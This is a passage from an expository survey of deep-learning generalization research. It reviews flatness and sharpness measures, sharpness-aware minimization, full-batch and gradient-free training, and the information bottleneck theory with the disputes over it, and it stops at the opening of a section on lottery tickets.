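Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory should predict the effect of a change everywhere it is supposed to apply, and that a good average can hide complete failures. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. For each comparison, they trained ten networks, changed one setting, and trained ten more. They discarded cases where the difference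 in generalization was too small to distinguish from chance.

Every measure had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair. One failure among thousands of comparisons would matter little to an engineer who wants a rule of thumb, but many measures failed in most of the comparisons where only depth changed. One flatness measure predicted generalization well when networks grew from three layers to four but failed completely when they grew from four to five. Changes in width mostly had no measurable effect, and only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained after the filtering.

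The two studies' results are compatible. Flatness measures also did fairly well on average in the 2020 experiments, and most measures correctly predicted that more training data would help. But if flatness were the general cause of good generalization, flatness measures should not get the direction of the change in generalization wrong when someone adds a layer.

### Sharpness-aware training

An intervention could, in principle, do more than any correlation to settle the matter. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, trains networks to avoid sharp minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This aims to lower the highest loss near the current weights. Keskar and colleagues had formulated the same goal in 2016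 but found that the exact calculation required too much computation.

SAM often improves test accuracy, particularly for vision transformers, image networks with the same basic design as today's language models. But it changes other things about training besides sharpness. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found no significant gain from SAM when they used the whole dataset as a single batch. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often ended in sharper minima and could still generalize better. They suggest that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function being learned. In their small artificial tasks, a tighter boundary between two classes made the minimum sharper even when the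 network classified new points perfectly. SAM's success is therefore weak evidence that flatness improves generalization.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) asked whether adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not change, would predict generalization in newer and larger networks. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

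Neither held. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed for further training, some did far better than others on sentences unlike their training data, but sharpness didn't predict which, and its correlation with error never exceeded 0.04. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, the flatter ones did consistently worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

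The learning rate probably explains the CLIP result. Gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the two-weight model, this limit is 1 at (1, 1) but only 0.02 at (0.1, 10), so a high learning rate rules out sharp minima. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that networks trained with higher learning rates also had lower adaptive sharpness. A high learning rate often improves generalization in image networks trained from scratch, which makes flatness appear helpful, but it can destroy useful features in a pretrained network, which makes flatness appear harmful. Jiang and colleagues had warned about this kind of misleading correlation.

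Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the kind of small networks on which flatness had once predicted generalization well. In a set of 200 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness tracked test error closely among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but poorly across all 200.

They then analyzed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A small sum suggests good generalization when only a few inputs matter, whereas a small maximum does so when all inputs matter about equally. The right definition of sharpness therefore depends on the data, even in this model.

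Theorists have proved that flat minima generalize in some special cases, such as certain two-layer ReLU networks, but *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that the bounds are still sensitive to rescaling and are not tight for arbitrary networks. Small changes in design can also reverse such results. On one simple logical task, all the flattest two-layer ReLU networks generalize if the neurons have no biases, but when biases are added, one of the flattest networks gets every unseen example wrong. Even without a settled explanation, engineers reasonably continue to look for faster ways to reach flat minima, as in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026), because doing so has often improved performance.

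### Training without randomness

Keskar and colleagues combined the claim about flatness with a separate claim, that SGD owes its success to the randomness of its batches. In the information bottleneck theory, this randomness was also supposed to cause compression. Geiping and colleagues tested whether the randomness was necessary by training an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch.

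With standard settings, SGD reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images and full-batch training reached 75.42%. But the comparison was unequal, because in 300 passes through the data SGD took 117,000 steps and full-batch training took 300. With 3,000 steps and a gentler learning rate schedule, full-batch accuracy rose to 87.36%. Limiting the size of each step made training more stable and raised accuracy to 93.85%.

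To close the rest of the gap, they used a mathematical result about SGD. When its steps are not tiny, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

loss + (learning rate / 4) × average over batches of |gradient on the batch|²

The extra term favors solutions where the gradient is small on every batch, not only on average. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty, computed over fixed groups of 32 images, to full-batch training and doubled the learning rate. Accuracy reached 95.68%, matching SGD. Adding the penalty to SGD made little difference, as one would expect if SGD already had the same effect.

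Some randomness remained because the program cropped and mirrored the images at random. Preparing ten altered copies of each image in advance removed it. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

These experiments refute the claim that random batches are necessary for good generalization, at least on CIFAR-10. SGD may still have a useful bias, which the penalty was designed to imitate, but taking more steps and limiting their size closed most of the 20-point gap without the penalty. The successful full-batch solutions also looked flatter than the unsuccessful ones when Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss around them, so the experiments are stronger evidence against noise as the cause of good generalization than against flatness.

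### Training without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by training networks without gradients. In their simplest method, guess-and-check, they drew every weight at random from the range −1 to 1 and repeated this until a network got all the training examples right. They used a small image network to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. With few training examples, the networks found by guessing did about as well on new images as those trained with SGD.

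The guessing method works only for very small training sets. A function that assigned one of two labels to each example at random would fit n examples with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 examples. Networks can do better because they favor simple functions, as Mingard and colleagues showed experimentally, but guessing is still hopeless for 50,000 images.

Such results support the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill much more space than those that don't, so almost any search is likely to find one that generalizes well. The idea is closely related to flat minima, because a flat minimum fills more space than a sharp one. Restricting the weights to a fixed range also avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found, although the volumes then depend on the range.

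However, guessing doesn't always match gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guessing gets worse as networks become wider in matrix factorization, a simplified problem in which a model learns a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables. This was the first proven case of guessing doing worse than gradient descent.

Experiments on the volume hypothesis had also given conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the experiments had used training sets of very different sizes. They studied sizes in between with a sampling method from physics, which estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy without relying on blind guessing. Gradient-based training generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank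 as the training set grew. If that trend continues, the volume hypothesis could explain much of the generalization of networks trained on large datasets. But they studied binary networks, whose weights can take only two values, and it is still unknown whether the trend extends to the much larger networks used in practice.

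## The information bottleneck theory and its rise, 2015 to 2017

Keskar and colleagues credited the randomness of SGD with finding flat minima. Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thought it instead made a network's layers discard details of their inputs, and that this was why the network generalized. The mathematics behind his theory dates from 1999. The main experiment came out as a preprint in March 2017, and by that autumn much of the field had heard of it.

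### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. Suppose a college gives its applicants a test on which the four possible scores, 1 to 4, are equally common. Nobody who scores 1 later passes the course, a quarter of those who score 2 pass, three quarters of those who score 3 do, and everyone who scores 4 does. Call the test score X and the course result Y.

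Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Half of all students pass, so H(Y) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. For a student who scored 1 or 4, no uncertainty remains. For one who scored 2 or 3, the formula gives 0.81 bits. The average over all four scores is H(Y|X) = 0.41 bits, and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59 bits

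The result gives equally much information about the score, since I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). Two other properties matter for neural networks. First, renaming the scores A to D doesn't change the mutual information, because it depends only on which cases one can tell apart. Second, processing never adds information. If a clerk copies down only part of the score, the note can't contain more information about the result than the score did.

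### The bottleneck problem

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a precise definition of relevant information. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording of the same speech, and for many purposes it keeps everything that matters. But the standard theory of lossy compression requires an engineer to specify in advance which kinds of error matter, and for speech nobody knows how to do that. Their solution was to let a second variable decide. If the aim is to recognize words, the transcript determines which features of the sound are relevant. If the aim is to recognize speakers, their identity does. The problem is then to

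minimize I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

X is the input, Y is the variable to predict, and T is a compressed summary of X. I(X;T) is the number of bits of information T contains about X, and I(T;Y) is the number it contains about Y. β sets how much weight is given to keeping a bit about Y relative to removing a bit about X. The search covers every rule for turning inputs into summaries, including probabilistic rules.

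For the college, T could be the exact score, a note of whether it was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), or nothing. The last three columns give the quantity to minimize.

| Summary T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low or high | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.83 | −3.56 |
| Exact score | 2 | 0.59 | 1.41 | −0.38 | −3.94 |

Of these three, the best choice is to store nothing when β is 1, the low-or-high note when β is 4, and the exact score when β is 10. The note needs half as many bits as the exact score and keeps about three quarters of the relevant information. The information bottleneck bound is the curve showing the maximum relevant information that any summary can keep for each number of stored bits.

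Tishby and colleagues also derived equations that the best summaries satisfy. Under these equations, inputs that predict similar values of Y tend to share a summary. The derivation assumes that the learner already knows how often each X occurs with each Y, but a learner with a limited number of examples doesn't know this.

### Networks as bottlenecks

For years this was "a fundamental idea with no killer application", according to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*. Then Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that deep networks solve the bottleneck problem, at least approximately. They treated a layer's activations as a single summary T, so each layer becomes a point on the information plane, a chart with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. Because processing never adds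 information, a layer can't lie to the right of the layer before it, or above it. In a good network, each layer should move left by dropping irrelevant details while losing as little information about Y as possible.

They drew such a path for a typical network, but it was hypothetical, since they had run no experiments. Their case for compression rested on an earlier theorem about how far a finite sample can overstate the information that T carries about the label. The possible error grows in proportion to

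2^I(X;T) / √n

where n is the number of training examples. Dropping one bit about the input therefore tightens the guarantee as much as collecting four times as many examples would. They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". The theorem doesn't establish that, because it limits the worst case, and a network with a poor guarantee may still do well.

They were more cautious about training. They saw no reason to believe that existing methods would reach the best point on the chart, and hoped that someone would design methods that could. Two years later, Tishby was arguing that ordinary SGD reaches that point.

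### The experiment of March 2017

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, chose a task small enough for them to calculate every quantity directly. Each input had 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points on a sphere, giving 4,096 possible patterns. The label, 0 or 1, followed a rule that didn't depend on how the sphere was rotated. The labels were slightly random, so an input carried 0.99 bits about its label instead of 1. With a fully deterministic rule, mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one.

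The main network had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, with tanh activations in all but the last. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the patterns, usually 85% of them.

To measure information, they divided the range of tanh, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into. A layer's state, T, was the list of bins for all its neurons. They then ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted the states. A trained network always responds to the same pattern in the same way, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the states. A layer that puts every pattern in a different state keeps all 12 bits about the input, and one that sorts the patterns into two equally common states keeps 1 bit. In this experiment, compression means that more patterns share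 the same state.

Before training, the early layers were at the top right of the information plane and the deepest ones near the bottom left, because random weights had scrambled the signal as it passed through them. The layers moved up during the first few hundred passes through the data, then drifted slowly left for thousands more and ended close to the theoretical bound. All 50 networks followed similar paths.

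### Three claims

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew three conclusions, any of which could be true without the others.

One claim was that training has two phases. In a short fitting phase, layers gain information about the label, and in a long compression phase, they lose information about the input. In a Berkeley seminar, *A Deeper Understanding of Deep Learning*, Tishby (2017) said that compression takes about 80% of training time. The plots showed both phases clearly for two artificial tasks. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought the pattern was general but wrote that it "should be verified on larger problems". For MNIST, the preprint covered only the gradients, not the information in the layers.

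Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also wrote that they believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They computed I(T;Y) over all 4,096 patterns, including those the network hadn't trained on, so a layer's height on the chart reflects performance on new data. When the network trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers mostly kept rising while they compressed. When it trained on only 5%, the layers sank, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby blamed this overfitting largely on the compression phase. Compression therefore accompanied better generalization in one case and worse generalization in the other. They didn't test whether preventing compression would hurt generalization.

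Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that the randomness of SGD causes the compression. After about 350 passes through the training data, the average gradient became small compared with its variation from batch to batch. They argued that from then on the weights mostly wander at random, within the limits set by a low training error, and become as disordered as they can while still fitting the data. Such weights should leave the most uncertainty about which input produced a layer's state, and so give the lowest I(X;T). They left the rigorous version of this argument for later work.

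The evidence that noisy gradients caused compression was that both began at about the same pass through the training data. But Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that one expects gradients to become noisy whenever the training error stops falling, so the noise would have appeared whether or not it caused compression. Training the same networks without random batches, a method Geiping and colleagues later used to study generalization, would have been a better test.

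The random-wandering account also offered a reason why extra layers help. Suppose the time needed to compress grows exponentially with the amount of compression. Compressing by 6 units in one layer then takes e⁶, or about 403 steps, while compressing by 1 unit in each of six layers takes 6e, or about 16 steps in total. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer still hadn't learned the rule well after 10,000 passes, while those with six had learned it within 400.

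Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also inferred that if so many different random settings of the weights work equally well, attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless".

### Fame before review

In late June 2017 Tishby presented the results at a workshop in Berlin. The workshop was invitation-only and required no formal submission, according to its web page, TU Berlin's *Deep Learning*. A video of the talk went up on YouTube, and by August AI researchers were sharing it widely. The video led to the Quanta article of 21 September, according to Tishby's laboratory page, ELSC's *In memoriam*, which describes the theory as noticed "at last!"

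Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had emailed Tishby after watching the video. Quanta quoted the email, in which he called the talk extremely interesting and said it was rare to hear one with "a really original idea in it". He added that he would have to listen to it another 10,000 times to really understand it. Hinton was praising an idea he had not checked, though readers may have taken his email as a stronger endorsement.

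Quanta Magazine also reported a doubt from Andrew Saxe, then a researcher at Harvard, who observed that some very large networks generalize well without a long compression phase because engineers stop their training early. Tishby answered that those networks differed from standard ones. By then, he and Shwartz-Ziv had also seen both phases in a network with 330,000 connections trained on MNIST, in experiments that the preprint did not include. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," he told the magazine.

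Quanta's article spread quickly, and Wired reprinted it. The day after the article appeared, a member of a university reading group suggested the preprint because the article was "making the rounds". Van Schijndel replied with a link to the talk in the email *information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017). In October, the trade site insideHPC posted a video of Tishby under the headline *New Theory Unveils the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017). The post included several of Quanta's sentences but not Saxe's objection.

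The theory benefited from its timing. Four months before the preprint, Zhang and colleagues had shown that the standard theory couldn't explain why networks generalize, and Tishby had an answer that could be written in one line of mathematics. It also seemed to account for the stages of training, the usefulness of noise and the benefit of depth. Tishby thought it applied to houseflies and conscious beings too. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, still called it a "bold information-theoretic paradigm".

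Anyone could also watch the colored points in the plots climb and then turn left, without following the derivations. Tishby also had an established reputation. He had worked at MIT and Bell Labs and was among the first to bring methods from statistical physics into learning theory, according to the biography for his invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, *How do the Deep Learning layers converge to the Information Bottleneck limit* (Tishby, 2017). Of all this, only the moving points were evidence, and the best-known plots came from networks with 282 weights.

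His claims grew stronger over the year. The preprint had concluded that its findings could explain the success of deep learning if they held for general networks and tasks. In November, Tishby (2017) announced a colloquium at the Technion on a "novel comprehensive theory" in which SGD "actually achieves this optimal bound". The preprint had appeared only in a collection from an Intel research institute. In his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, submitted in June 2021, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) still listed it as a manuscript that no peer-reviewed venue had published.

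Blogs spread the theory and then the first organized criticism of it. On 15 November 2017 Adrian Colyer, who summarized research papers on his blog, wrote in *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017) that the preprint "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". One reader commented that they weren't sure what would happen with ReLU neurons, which were far more common in practice than tanh. Nine days later Colyer published *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), about an anonymous ICLR submission of the same name. In it, Saxe and his co-authors reported that none of the three claims holds in general.

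## Tests of the information bottleneck theory, 2017 to 2026

Andrew Saxe, who had voiced a doubt about the theory in Quanta Magazine, tested it with six co-authors in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, published at ICLR in 2018. They reran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and saw the same fitting and compression phases, but the compression phase vanished when they changed the activation function. Researchers have argued about compression ever since, often over how to measure it.

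### From tanh to ReLU

Saxe and colleagues replaced the original network's tanh neurons with ReLU in every layer except the output. ReLU has no upper limit, so to estimate information they divided the range of activations reached during training into 100 bins. Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still did well on test data. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU with a different way of estimating information.

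A network with three neurons in a row shows the cause. The input X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the middle neuron computes tanh(wX), where w is its weight. As in the original experiment, the measured information is the entropy of the neuron's output after it is sorted into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The table gives the results for five weights. The ReLU column uses bins of the same width, extended upward without limit.

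| Weight w | Tanh outputs in the two end bins | Information, tanh | Information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

With a very small weight, the tanh outputs all fall near zero, in a few bins. At a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, which gives nearly the maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. Larger weights push the outputs into the flat parts of the curve, until the bin reveals little more than the input's sign, which is 1 bit. With ReLU, negative inputs all give zero, but the outputs for positive inputs spread over more bins as the weight grows.

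Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so a tanh network moves down the table. Saxe and colleagues found that activations in the full network did reach the flat parts of the tanh curve during training. This also explains why learning slows in the compression phase, since a neuron on a flat part of its curve passes back almost no gradient. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed the slow phase to randomly wandering weights.

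### A finite number for an infinite quantity

Tanh never becomes completely flat, so two different inputs always give different outputs, even if the outputs differ only in the twentieth decimal place. The exact output therefore identifies the exact input, whatever the weight. Specifying an exact number from a continuous range takes infinitely many bits, so the true mutual information is infinite in every row of the tanh column.

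The original experiment used only 4,096 input patterns, so a layer could hold at most 12 bits of information about the input. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that a network with random starting weights almost always gives each pattern its own activations. Each layer then holds all 12 bits before, during and after training. The true amount of information doesn't fall during training, whether the inputs are continuous or a finite list.

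A binned estimate of mutual information can fall during training because binning discards the differences within each bin. The network doesn't discard them, since each layer passes its exact activations to the next. The estimate therefore depends on the bin width the researcher chooses. Geiger gives an example with 512 data points in four equally common classes, where each class forms a cluster. The estimate is 0 bits if one bin covers all the points, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits if each point has its own bin.

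Two networks that compute the same function can also get different values. Take a neuron without an activation function and add noise with a variance of 1 to its output, purely for the measurement. Its information about the input X is then

I = ½ log₂(1 + w²)

If the incoming weight grows from 1 to 10 and the outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor, as in Dinh and colleagues' argument about sharpness, the information rises from 0.5 to 3.3 bits.

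This problem affects the critics' ReLU results too. If the bins in the table grew in proportion to the weight, the measured information for ReLU would stay constant. The experiment shows that the compression phase depends on the activation function and the bins, but not that ReLU layers carry more and more information about their inputs.

Some published charts show values that are impossible for mutual information. Geiger describes a network in which a wide layer appeared to contain more information about the input than the narrower layer that fed it. Processing can't add information about the input, so the wide layer's value must have been higher only because it had more neurons, and therefore more possible combinations of bins.

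### Generalization with and without compression

Saxe and colleagues used linear networks, which have no activation function, to test whether compression makes networks generalize. A teacher network generated the data by applying fixed random weights to random inputs and adding noise, and a student network learned from those examples. In this setup, researchers can calculate the student's exact error on new data, and also the information in each layer if they assume a fixed amount of noise for the measurement.

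No linear student compressed, but some generalized well and others overfitted badly. The overfitting was worst when the number of training examples equaled the number of inputs. Saxe and colleagues then retrained the original tanh network on only 30% of the patterns. It compressed substantially but overfitted somewhat. Together with the earlier runs, this gave them all four combinations:

| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
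|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network, original setup | Tanh network, 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear student | Linear student with as many examples as inputs |

These are counterexamples to a general rule, but they don't rule out a weaker connection. In the linear experiments, every input varied equally and was about equally relevant. In real data, the inputs that vary most may also matter most, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't studied that case.

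They did examine the intuition behind the theory, that a network must learn to ignore irrelevant details. They gave a linear student network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that were noise. Its information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, but a chart of total information can't show this because the total kept increasing. The network learned to ignore the noise while it was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterward.

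### Compression without random batches

Saxe and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent to test the claim that SGD's randomness causes compression. The tanh network compressed about as much as it did with SGD, and the ReLU network again didn't compress.

They also examined the supposed sign that compression is about to begin, the point in training when the average gradient becomes small compared with its variation between examples. This happened in every network they trained, including linear networks that never compressed.

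The theoretical argument also had a gap. It inferred uncertainty about the input to a single trained network from disorder in the weights, but that disorder describes how the weights differ between training runs. A thousand runs could produce a thousand different sets of weights, with each network still giving every input its own state.

This claim has the clearest verdict of the three. Saxe and colleagues trained networks without random batches and compression still occurred, so random batches aren't necessary for it. The training method may still affect how much compression occurs. Geiger cites a study in which SGD compressed the output layer more than Adam, a popular alternative, but both methods normally use random batches.

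### The defense

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied in ICLR's public review thread before the conference had made its decision. Their reply was titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). They wrote that Saxe and his co-authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two further estimation methods and still found no compression phase with ReLU.

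In an updated journal version from December 2019, Saxe and colleagues argued that the dispute wasn't simply about finding a more accurate estimator. This reply is strong because the true mutual information is infinite or constant, so a perfectly accurate estimator would show no compression with tanh either. They also pointed out that Tishby and Zaslavsky had themselves noted the problem of infinite information in 2015.

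The critics' wording became stronger over these two years. In the draft that Colyer summarized in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, they wrote that their results "complicate" the theory. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they attributed the original findings to "assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) provided better evidence for the defense. They adjusted the bins to each layer's activations at every stage of training, so uniform growth in the activations couldn't change the result. Geiger reports that they saw compression in some ReLU networks, depending on the random starting weights, though not on average. With weight decay, ReLU networks did compress, so compression doesn't require an activation function that levels off at both ends.

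The same experiments gave less support to the idea of two fixed phases. Depending on the starting weights, the information could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or hardly change. Chelombiev and colleagues did find that compression in the output layer tended to accompany good generalization. Geiger considers this plausible because a network's outputs settle into fewer patterns as its predictions become more confident. Compression in that layer may just reflect that the network has learned the task.

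Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2019) built a new estimator and saw compression on MNIST with both tanh and ReLU, including in the kind of ReLU network the two sides had argued about. But their method also starts by sorting activations into bins, so Geiger thinks it may have detected activations moving closer together without any loss of information.

Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) later offered a theoretical defense. They related the information that a network keeps about its input to bounds on its generalization error, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025). Such a bound can show that keeping little information about the input is one way to generalize well, but not that successful networks generalize this way. If the information is infinite, a bound that grows with it provides no guarantee.

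### Noisy and rounded networks

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) changed the network instead of the estimator, adding random noise to every neuron's output. Each layer's information about the input was then finite, and a fall in it was a real loss. According to Geiger, this information could rise and fall several times during training.

When information about the input fell, the network was usually gathering examples of the same class into tight clusters. The noise in these networks makes points in a tight cluster hard to tell apart, so information about the individual input disappears while information about its class survives. Goldfeld and colleagues argued for studying clustering itself, and said that binning is a reasonable way to measure it even in networks without noise. However, one of their networks reached top accuracy without forming clusters.

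Geiger extended this interpretation to most of the field. He concluded that what researchers had called compression in ordinary networks without noise was usually geometric, meaning that the activations had clustered or shrunk relative to the bins. His table lists 20 groups of experiments, including the original. Six found compression, five didn't, and nine had mixed results. He warns that different estimators measure different things, so two studies with opposite results may not disagree, and the tally can't settle whether networks compress.

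Six of the 20 papers argued against a causal link between compression and generalization. In one of these, from 2020, Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alemi studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which the information is finite, and observed no compression. Geiger judged the evidence for a causal link less convincing than the evidence against it. He also remarked that the 2017 preprint had more than 700 citations but had still not passed peer review, and took this as a sign that the field accepts unpublished work.

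Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks that round each activation to one of 256 values before passing it on. Because the rounding is part of the network, they could calculate the information exactly by counting. They trained 50 tanh and 50 ReLU networks on the original task.

With tanh, Lorenzen and colleagues saw compression in the output layer and the last hidden layer, while the earlier layers kept nearly all the information. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed. They concluded that the original results were not artifacts of binning. This is fair for the last two layers of the tanh network, but in the earlier layers the compression seen with 30 bins disappeared. The leveling off of tanh could still explain the compression that remained, since a network that rounds its outputs really does lose the difference between two outputs close to 1.

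They also varied how coarsely the networks rounded. At 32 bits, the usual precision, the networks lost almost no information. At 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, the charts resembled those made with bins, but the networks fitted the data less well. Coarse binning therefore seems to discard differences that ordinary networks use.

Lorenzen and colleagues then trained ReLU networks on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. These did show small compression phases, but the narrow layers limited their accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95% but lost so little information that almost nothing was visible in the charts. The method therefore works best on networks that are too inaccurate to be useful in practice.

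### A new quantity and a larger comparison

Westphal and colleagues tried to rescue the theory by redefining compression in terms of synergy, which is information that inputs provide only in combination. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two coins shows heads, you can work it out from both coins, but one coin alone gives you no information about it. Westphal and colleagues measure how much information individual inputs, and all the inputs except one, provide about the network's correct predictions, rather than how much information a layer contains about the input. They call a fall in this quantity compression.

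By this measure, networks compressed on the original task with all five activation functions tested, while the old measure showed compression only with tanh. Results were similar in image networks of 20 to 110 layers and in the language model BERT. Across the image networks, a related measure of synergy correlated at −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance, but the networks differed in depth, which could have affected both synergy and the gap.

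The new theory doesn't defend the old claim, because its measure covers only inputs and outputs, not the hidden layers that were supposed to compress. Westphal and colleagues connect the two theories mathematically in the case where a network gets every training label right. In that case, their measure of complexity depends only on the inputs and labels, so it has the same value for every such network and can't distinguish those that will generalize from those that won't. They also measured information mainly by binning, though they repeated their results with another method.

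The geometric interpretation has its own difficulties. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, June 2026) compared about 500 trained models with eight architectures on five datasets of images and text. All the models contained noise that kept the information finite. In one group, the network learned how much noise to add, and training penalized it for keeping information. The other group used a form of dropout that multiplies activations by random numbers close to 1.

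Models with tighter clusters mostly contained more information about their inputs, when they should have contained less if clustering and loss of information were the same thing. On the training data, the rank correlation between information and the looseness of the clusters was −0.75 in the first group and −0.46 in the second. This is because a tight cluster hides individual inputs only if the noise is large compared with the distances inside it. A network with little noise can therefore keep its inputs distinct even when its clusters are tight. Enough noise can also make a network lose information without any clustering.

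The correlation wasn't stable either. It was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three dropout setups that Adilova and colleagues examined more closely. They suspect that how well a model generalizes affects both quantities, but they haven't tested this. Their results show that clustering can't substitute for measuring information. This doesn't contradict the results of Goldfeld and colleagues, who tracked networks with a fixed amount of noise over the course of training, whereas Adilova and colleagues compared finished models.

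### What is left of compression

The claim that deep networks generally learn in a fitting phase followed by a compression phase is false. Most studies see a fitting phase, in which layers gain information about the label, but compression depends on the activation function, the starting weights, the regularization, the layer and the method of measurement. It is most common in the output layer, as one would expect, because the network is reducing each input to a class. Geiger found that the layers of convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, seemed to preserve nearly all information throughout training.

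Compression has also failed as a general explanation of why networks generalize. Researchers have designed some networks to be reversible, so that the input can be reconstructed exactly from their hidden layers. These layers can't lose information, yet Adilova and colleagues note that such networks match the best conventional ones. Compression therefore isn't necessary for good generalization, and the overfitted tanh network shows that it isn't sufficient. It may still help in particular cases. In the first group of models that Adilova and colleagues trained, those that kept more information were usually more accurate on test data, but the training objective deliberately traded accuracy against information, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

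None of this refutes the 1999 mathematics, which defines a good summary but does not describe what SGD does. Saxe and colleagues made the same point and suggested that the principle could lead to new training methods for networks with built-in noise. Engineers have since used such methods to combine several kinds of data and to train one network for several tasks.

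## The lottery ticket hypothesis and the dispute over learning rates, 2018 to 2019

Results on the lottery ticket hypothesis depended most on the learning rate, much as the information bottleneck theory's compression phase depended on the activation function. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), first posted on 9 March 2018, proposed that a large network contains a small part that could have learned the task alone, because its weights happened to start at suitable values. Within about a year, two other groups had reported that in larger networks trained in the usual way, the original starting values either made no difference or were not enough.

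### Pruning and resetting

Pruning means removing weights from a trained network, usually to reduce the memory and computation it needs. A common rule is to remove the weights closest to zero, since they add least to the sums that neurons compute. Engineers can often remove more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy, though they usually need to train the remaining weights further, which is called fine-tuning. A mask records which weights stay, with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. Multiplying the weights by the mask sets the removed ones to zero.

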